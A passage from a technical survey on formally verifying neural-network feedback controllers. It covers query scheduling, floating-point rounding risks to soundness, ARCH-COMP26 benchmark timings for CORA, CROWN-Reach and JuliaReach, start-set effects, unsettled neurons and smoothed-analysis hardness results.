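Several methods mix concrete and symbolic queries. A fixed schedule inserts a symbolic query after a set number of concrete ones, while *TTT* (2024) chooses the times automatically, within a given limit on computation. Rober and How's algorithm, CARV, bases the schedule on the unsafe set. It computes one-step boxes as long as these stay clear of the unsafe set, since even a loose box is enough to prove safety there. When a box touches the unsafe set, CARV recomputes it with a multi-step query from an earlier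 state set, using at most a fixed number of steps. If that fails, it recomputes the sequence from the start with queries of the maximum length. In an example with two state variables, the box at step 5 violated a speed limit, and a five-step query from the start set showed that the violation came from the approximation.

### Rounding in the solver

Most solvers use double-precision floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions, keeping 53 binary digits and rounding off the rest. Long coefficients therefore do not slow these solvers down, but they make the answers less accurate.

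In the one-neuron loop, rounding can make the computed trajectory very different from the exact one. From x(0) = 0.2, the exact trajectory alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever. The nearest double-precision number to 0.2 is too large by about 10^(−17), and each step doubles this error. After 50 steps it exceeds 0.01. At step 55 the computed state is exactly 0, and it stays there. If the loop is unsafe when its state is at least 3/4 at step 100, a verifier that relied on this simulation would wrongly report the loop as safe, because the exact state at that step is 0.8.

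Keeping a separate variable for every step, as in the membership proof for NP, stops the coefficients from growing, but errors can still grow. Solvers accept a solution if it violates each constraint by no more than a small tolerance, often about 10^(−6). In a chain of 20 equations x(t+1) = 2x(t), violations of this size can produce an error of about 1 in the last state. Loose bounds cause a similar problem in the encoding of a neuron. A solver may accept b = 10^(−6) as zero, but if the bound u is a million, the constraint y ≤ u·b still allows an output of 1 from a neuron that should be off.

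A tolerance of this kind makes the solver accept too much, so its typical result is a false alarm. The verifier can detect a false alarm by simulating the reported start state in exact arithmetic, which takes polynomial time for a unary horizon. *Soundness*, the guarantee that a "safe" verdict is correct, is at risk when rounding makes the solver reject too much. This can happen in three ways:

- The solver rounds a neuron's bounds inwards and fixes the neuron as on or off when both are possible.
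- It discards a subproblem as having no solution, although a narrow set of solutions exists.
- It stops before finding the true maximum of a state variable, and the verifier uses the best value found so far as an upper bound. The valid bound is the limit that the solver has proved no solution can exceed.

A verifier can check the second kind of decision afterwards. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. When a floating-point solver computes the multiples, the sum has the form r·x ≤ −1, where the entries of r are tiny but not exactly zero. If every variable lies between −R and R, then r·x is at least −R times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of r. As long as R times this sum is less than 1, the contradiction holds, and exact arithmetic can confirm it quickly. Branch and bound needs one such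 check for every subproblem it discards.

The check fails if R is too large. Bounds that widen sixfold at each step grow by a factor of about 4 × 10^15 in 20 steps, while double precision has only about 16 decimal digits. Soundness is therefore most at risk with long horizons, loops that stretch distances and loose bounds, especially if the reachable states pass close to the target. In these cases the verifier needs tighter bounds, more digits or exact fractions.

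Methods based on boxes and linear bounds can account for rounding error with little extra computation by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The enclosure then always contains the exact reachable set, and the extra width adds to the error carried into the next step. For semidefinite programs, the verifier has to confirm that the solver's matrices satisfy the required inequality exactly, for example by leaving a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

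## What measured running times show

In published benchmarks, the state dimension, neuron count and horizon do not predict well which control systems a verification tool can handle. The size of the start set, the controller's training and the growth of errors from step to step explain more of the differences. Two controllers with the same architecture, plant, start set and horizon can differ in verification time by a factor of more than 100. When tools fail in these benchmarks, it is usually because their bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, not because they run out of time.

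### The competition results

The most comparable measurements come from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural-network controllers, all run on the same server. The table shows results for three tools on nine problems from these benchmarks. A time without a comment means the tool proved the requirement, and a dash means the tool has no listed result.

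| Problem | d | N | k | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 128 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
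| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | not stated | 20 | unknown after 5.6 s | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller start set only, 9.5 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | unknown after 95 s | – | smaller start set only, 7.5 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | not stated | 500 | smaller start set only, 227 s | unknown after 6.5 s | – |

(CROWN-Reach's entry for the cart and pole comes from a problem listed as "balancing", which appears to be the same benchmark.)

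The unicycle and the docking spacecraft have the same number of state variables, almost the same number of neurons and similar horizons. All three tools solved the unicycle within 11 seconds, but neither of the two tools with docking results could prove the docking requirement for the full start set. The quadrotor has three times as many state variables as the docking spacecraft, but CORA verified it in 33 seconds.

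Unlike in ReLU feedback loops, most of the plants in these systems are nonlinear and move continuously between control steps, and several of the networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The tools over-approximate the reachable states. CORA encloses the states in polynomial zonotopes, which are zonotopes with curved boundaries. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach enclose the plant's motion in polynomials with error intervals and bound the network separately. None of the three searches over all activation patterns, so the results show how quickly errors accumulate, but not how long an exact search would take.

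The fourth tool, immrax, treats the controller as if it acted continuously, which is a different problem and can have a different answer. The other three tools proved that the single-pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found a trajectory that violates the requirement under continuous feedback.

The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, though Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation. Participants tuned the settings for each benchmark, and the reported times exclude this tuning.

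### Unsafe systems are often quick to refute

The airplane benchmark has 12 state variables, as many as the quadrotor, but its controller violates the requirement. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation in under seven seconds. JuliaReach only had to enclose one trajectory, which started from the highest permitted value of every variable and left the safe set within seven control steps.

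In this example, a corner of the start box was a good guess. Finding a violation would be much harder if only a tiny part of the start set led to one, as in the reductions from 3-SAT.

A competition can avoid part of the difficulty, as happened with an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. The system issues a climb or descent instruction every second, and the pilot can respond with up to three accelerations. Ten steps therefore allow up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of accelerations. The requirement covers all of them, but the participants considered only one rule at a time for choosing the acceleration, either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

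The safety result depends on the rule used to choose the acceleration. From an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for the middle acceleration but found a collision risk for the other rule. The aircraft is therefore unsafe under the original requirement, and the short running time for the "safe" result does not measure the time needed to check every response.

### Slow computation or loose bounds

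Sasaki and colleagues report no timeouts. CORA stopped without a verdict on the double pendulum after 5.6 seconds, although CROWN-Reach proved the same requirement in 67 seconds. With the same settings, more time would not have helped CORA, because its enclosure was already too large.

A comparison with the previous year also shows that speed can improve without much gain in precision. *ARCH-COMP25 AINNCS* (Manzanas Lopez, 2025) lists 2,399 seconds for JuliaReach on the double pendulum and 232 seconds on a cart stabilised by a rotating weight. In 2026, after the developers rewrote much of the underlying software, the times on the same hardware were 825 and 66 seconds. JuliaReach became about three times as fast on these problems, but the set of problems each tool could solve remained essentially the same.

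Loose bounds can still cause long running times if a tool compensates by splitting the start set. CROWN-Reach did this in five of its successful runs.

| Problem | Boxes | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2.9 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 5 × 5 = 25 | 22.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 | 67 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 40 × 16 = 640 | 135 s |
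| Quadrotor | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 | 3,466 s |

Ranking by number of boxes gives the same order as ranking by time. The times are not proportional to the number of boxes, partly because CROWN-Reach analyses many boxes in parallel and partly because the plants differ. JuliaReach took about 0.3 seconds per box for the single pendulum, the unicycle and the cart with the rotating weight, but 11 seconds per box for the double pendulum, whose equations of motion are much more complicated.

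Bounds can become loose even when the true reachable set shrinks, as in the earlier rotating-plant example. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) compares a zonotope enclosure with 2,000 simulated trajectories over up to 40 steps, using networks of two depths and 60 runs per depth. The set of simulated states contracted by a factor of more than 10,000, while the enclosure diverged from it.

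The method simplified the zonotope after every step to keep the computation manageable. A further check tested whether this simplification caused the divergence. The median step at which the enclosure became more than 100 times larger than the simulated set did not change, so the simplification is probably not the main cause. Simulation can miss extreme states, but that would not easily explain a gap this large.

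### The same architecture with different training

The navigation benchmark comes close to a controlled experiment because it tests two controllers with the same plant, start set and requirement. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after 30 control steps. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a smooth output layer. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states, and the other, the robust controller, with a method that uses whole sets of possible states.

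CORA verified the robust controller 181 times faster than the standard one, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times faster. JuliaReach proved the requirement only for the robust controller. No formula in d, N, L and k alone can explain these differences, because both controllers have the same four values.

Small differences in error growth per step may explain the large difference in the number of boxes. The robot's heading and speed have exact starting values, so CROWN-Reach had to divide only the two position coordinates. It used 640 boxes for the standard controller. That is about 25 divisions per coordinate on average, compared with 5 per coordinate for the robust controller. If the error grows by a constant factor per step and the divisions were just fine enough to compensate, that factor is about 1.11 for the standard controller and 1.06 for the robust one. Over 30 steps, this difference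 of about 5% per step leads to a 26-fold difference in the number of boxes.

This example also shows that, for splitting, the number of uncertain directions matters more than the state dimension d. The system has four state variables, but only two are uncertain at the start. In the quadrotor benchmark, six of the 12 variables have exact initial values.

### The size and position of the start set

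JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for the full start set, in which six variables range from −0.4 to 0.4. Shrinking those ranges to −0.004 to 0.004, with the same plant, network and horizon, allowed it to succeed in about ten seconds.

Covering the original start set with boxes of the smaller size would require 100^6 = 10^12 boxes. Processing them one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take about 300,000 years. But CORA verified the full set in 33 seconds. The exponential dependence on the number of uncertain variables therefore comes from uniform splitting, and a tool with tighter bounds can avoid most of it on a particular system.

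For the cart and pole, CORA succeeded only after every side of the start box was reduced to 40% of its length, which left about 2.6% of the original volume. Dividing the range of each of the four variables into three would split the original box into 81 boxes, each slightly smaller than the one CORA verified. If each took as long as that one, verifying all 81 would take about five hours. This estimate is optimistic, since boxes at the edge of the start set may be harder to verify than the one in the middle.

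The docking benchmark shows that the start set's position can matter as well as its size. JuliaReach proved the requirement with the range of both velocities halved, from ±0.28 to ±0.14. The requirement is a speed limit that increases with the distance to the other spacecraft and is about 0.403 at the nearest corner of the start set. A spacecraft there can have a speed of up to 0.396 in the original problem, but only 0.198 in the smaller one. Halving the range therefore made the set smaller and also increased the smallest initial safety margin from 0.007 to 0.205.

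Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking benchmark to its nonlinear speed limit, but this is probably only part of the explanation. In CORA's results, the enclosure of the spacecraft's position grows enormously over time, while the simulated trajectories appear stable. The reachability computation causes this growth, which would also make a linear requirement hard to verify.

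### Longer horizons and larger networks

The effect of the horizon is difficult to isolate in the competition because only one benchmark, the cart and pole with 500 steps, has more than 50. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that its high control frequency makes the bounds looser, because the tool has to combine the network's error with the plant's error at every step. The unicycle also runs for ten seconds but has only 50 steps, so the number of steps may matter more than the physical time.

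The cart and pole has a particularly strict requirement, however. After eight seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero, although the position and angle can start up to 0.1 away. The benchmark does not show how much of the difficulty comes from this precision and how much from the horizon. The double pendulum, with 20 steps, was harder for all three tools than the unicycle, with 50. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that performance degrades rapidly as horizons or system complexity grow. The competition results are consistent with this claim but do not test it directly.

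*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) varies the network's size from 10 to 240 neurons, training each network until the set of possible outputs avoids an unsafe region. An older method, whose representation of this set grows exponentially with the number of neurons, did not finish in a reasonable time for networks with more than 30 neurons. The hybrid-zonotope method, whose representation grows linearly, succeeded for every size.

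Solving the mixed-integer program that this method requires took surprisingly little time. Computing the gradient for training took 38.5% of the total time with 10 neurons and 97.9% with 240, so the exponential search was not the main obstacle at these sizes. The experiment covers only a single pass through the network, so it does not show what happens when k increases.

Exact searches become too slow for larger systems. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks, while tools that propagate sets lose too much precision. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, starts with linear bounds over the whole horizon and then splits the problem where necessary, either by dividing the range of a state variable at an intermediate step or by fixing a neuron as on or off. It processes many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors.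 *Closing the Loop* reports significant improvements over existing tools.

### Unsettled neurons as a predictor

The number U of unsettled neuron evaluations is a better measure of the size of the search than the total kN. Branch and bound solves fewer than 2^(U+1) linear programs, so reachability with a fast bounding method is fixed-parameter tractable in U, regardless of the state dimension and the total number of neurons.

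The one-neuron loop x(t+1) = 2x(t) − 4 max(0, x(t) − 1/2) shows how U depends on the start set. The neuron is on at the fixed point 2/3, and each step doubles the distance from that point as long as the neuron stays on. The table gives the number of steps at which the neuron can be on or off, for three start sets around the fixed point and a horizon of 20 steps.

| Start states | First step at which the neuron is unsettled | Unsettled evaluations out of 20 |
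|---|---|---|
| within 0.01 of 2/3 | 5 | 15 |
| within 0.001 of 2/3 | 8 | 12 |
| within 0.0001 of 2/3 | 11 | 9 |

All three problems have d = N = L = 1 and k = 20. Making the start set ten times smaller delays the first unsettled evaluation by about three steps, because the loop takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 steps to stretch the set back to its earlier size. If the loop stretched distances by only 10% per step, the delay would be about 24 steps. If the loop contracted towards the fixed point, the neuron would stay on and U would be zero.

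In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) directly tested how much unsettled neurons matter. They trained image classifiers with an added penalty that encourages neurons to keep the same sign for all permitted inputs. This made verification 4 to 13 times faster, beyond the speedup from setting many weights to zero. The networks were not controllers, but a mixed-integer solver has to make the same kind of choices for an unrolled feedback loop.

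U is still an imperfect predictor, because 2^(U+1) is only an upper limit. A solver may discard most combinations after fixing a few neurons if the target is far from the reachable states, but it may have to examine many more if they come very close to the target. U also depends on how tight the bounds are, so comparing U across systems is informative only if the same method produced the bounds.

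### Random noise does not remove the hardness

The worst-case proofs use carefully chosen weights, so hard instances might disappear when the weights change slightly. *Smoothed analysis* studies this possibility. An adversary chooses an instance, random noise changes its numbers, and the running time is averaged over the noise. It explains why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.

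Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that noise does not have the same effect on ReLU verification. The noise model adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ to every weight and constant in the network, rounds each result to a fixed number of binary digits, and limits it to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and the safety threshold stay unchanged.

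The theorem shows that if a verifier always gave the correct answer, and its average running time were polynomial in the network size, the number of digits and 1/σ for every original network, then randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Few researchers believe they can. The result already holds for σ = 2^(−11), or about 0.0005, and for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per neuron and original weights between −1 and 1.

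The proof has three main steps.

1. **Start with a large gap.** By a theorem of Johan Håstad, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with a satisfying assignment from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses.
2. **Translate the gap into an output.** For a formula with m clauses, Soltanalian constructs a network with four neurons per clause. Its largest output on the unit box is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest possible number of violated clauses. This is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 3m/10 otherwise. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.
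3. **Compare the margin with the noise.** Changing one weight or constant can change the output only by a limited amount. For σ = 2^(−11), the proof's bound on the combined effect of all the changes is about 0.009m on average, which is less than the margin of about 0.017m. The probability that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

An algorithm for 3-SAT could therefore construct the network, add the noise and run the verifier. For large formulas, the noisy network almost always has the same answer as the original.

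A computational check illustrates why the gap has to grow with the network. Soltanalian combined up to 128 independent blocks and determined how much noise the proof's error bound could tolerate in half of all cases. When every block contributed to the gap, the tolerable noise stayed at about 0.0011. When only one block did, it fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085. Noise can eliminate hard instances whose answer depends on one small detail, but the difference between "safe" and "unsafe" in the theorem's instances withstands more noise.

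The theorem applies to one step of a ReLU feedback loop, because the plant can store the network's output as a state variable. It does not show that low-dimensional problems with long horizons remain hard under noise. For example, the SUBSET-SUM loop distinguishes the choices for the fifth number by thresholds only 5^(−5) ≈ 0.0003 apart. Noise with σ = 0.0005 would usually destroy this encoding, so in this respect constructions that store a long sequence of choices in one variable are more artificial than those that use many state variables.

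As Soltanalian emphasises, the result does not predict the running time for networks trained on real data. An adversary chooses the original network, and the noise changes its weights only slightly. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms for a fixed input dimension, a limited number of unsettled neurons, or training that creates large safety margins.

### Linear regions in trained networks

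Trained networks appear to have far fewer linear regions than the worst-case bounds allow. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that networks with random initial weights have, on average, at most on the order of M^d activation patterns, where M is the total number of neurons and d is the input dimension, so the exponent does not depend on depth. In the paper's experiments, the number of patterns stayed close to this prediction during training, even when the network had to memorise random data.

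This is compatible with Soltanalian's theorem because the hard networks in its proof have an input for each variable of the formula, so d grows with the number of variables and M^d grows exponentially. A network can have far fewer linear regions than the maximum and still have far too many to list.

The same estimate may not hold for feedback loops, because the theorem assumes random weights in every layer, while an unrolled loop repeats the same weights at every step. The one-neuron loop, for example, has 2^30 linear regions after 30 steps, far more than the estimate would give. If the estimate did hold, ten steps of a 50-neuron controller with two state variables would have on the order of 500² = 250,000 linear regions, compared with the worst-case bound of about 10^31.

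A stabilising controller often has the opposite effect. If it brings all start states into a set where every neuron has a constant sign, and the loop never leaves that set, further steps create no new linear regions.
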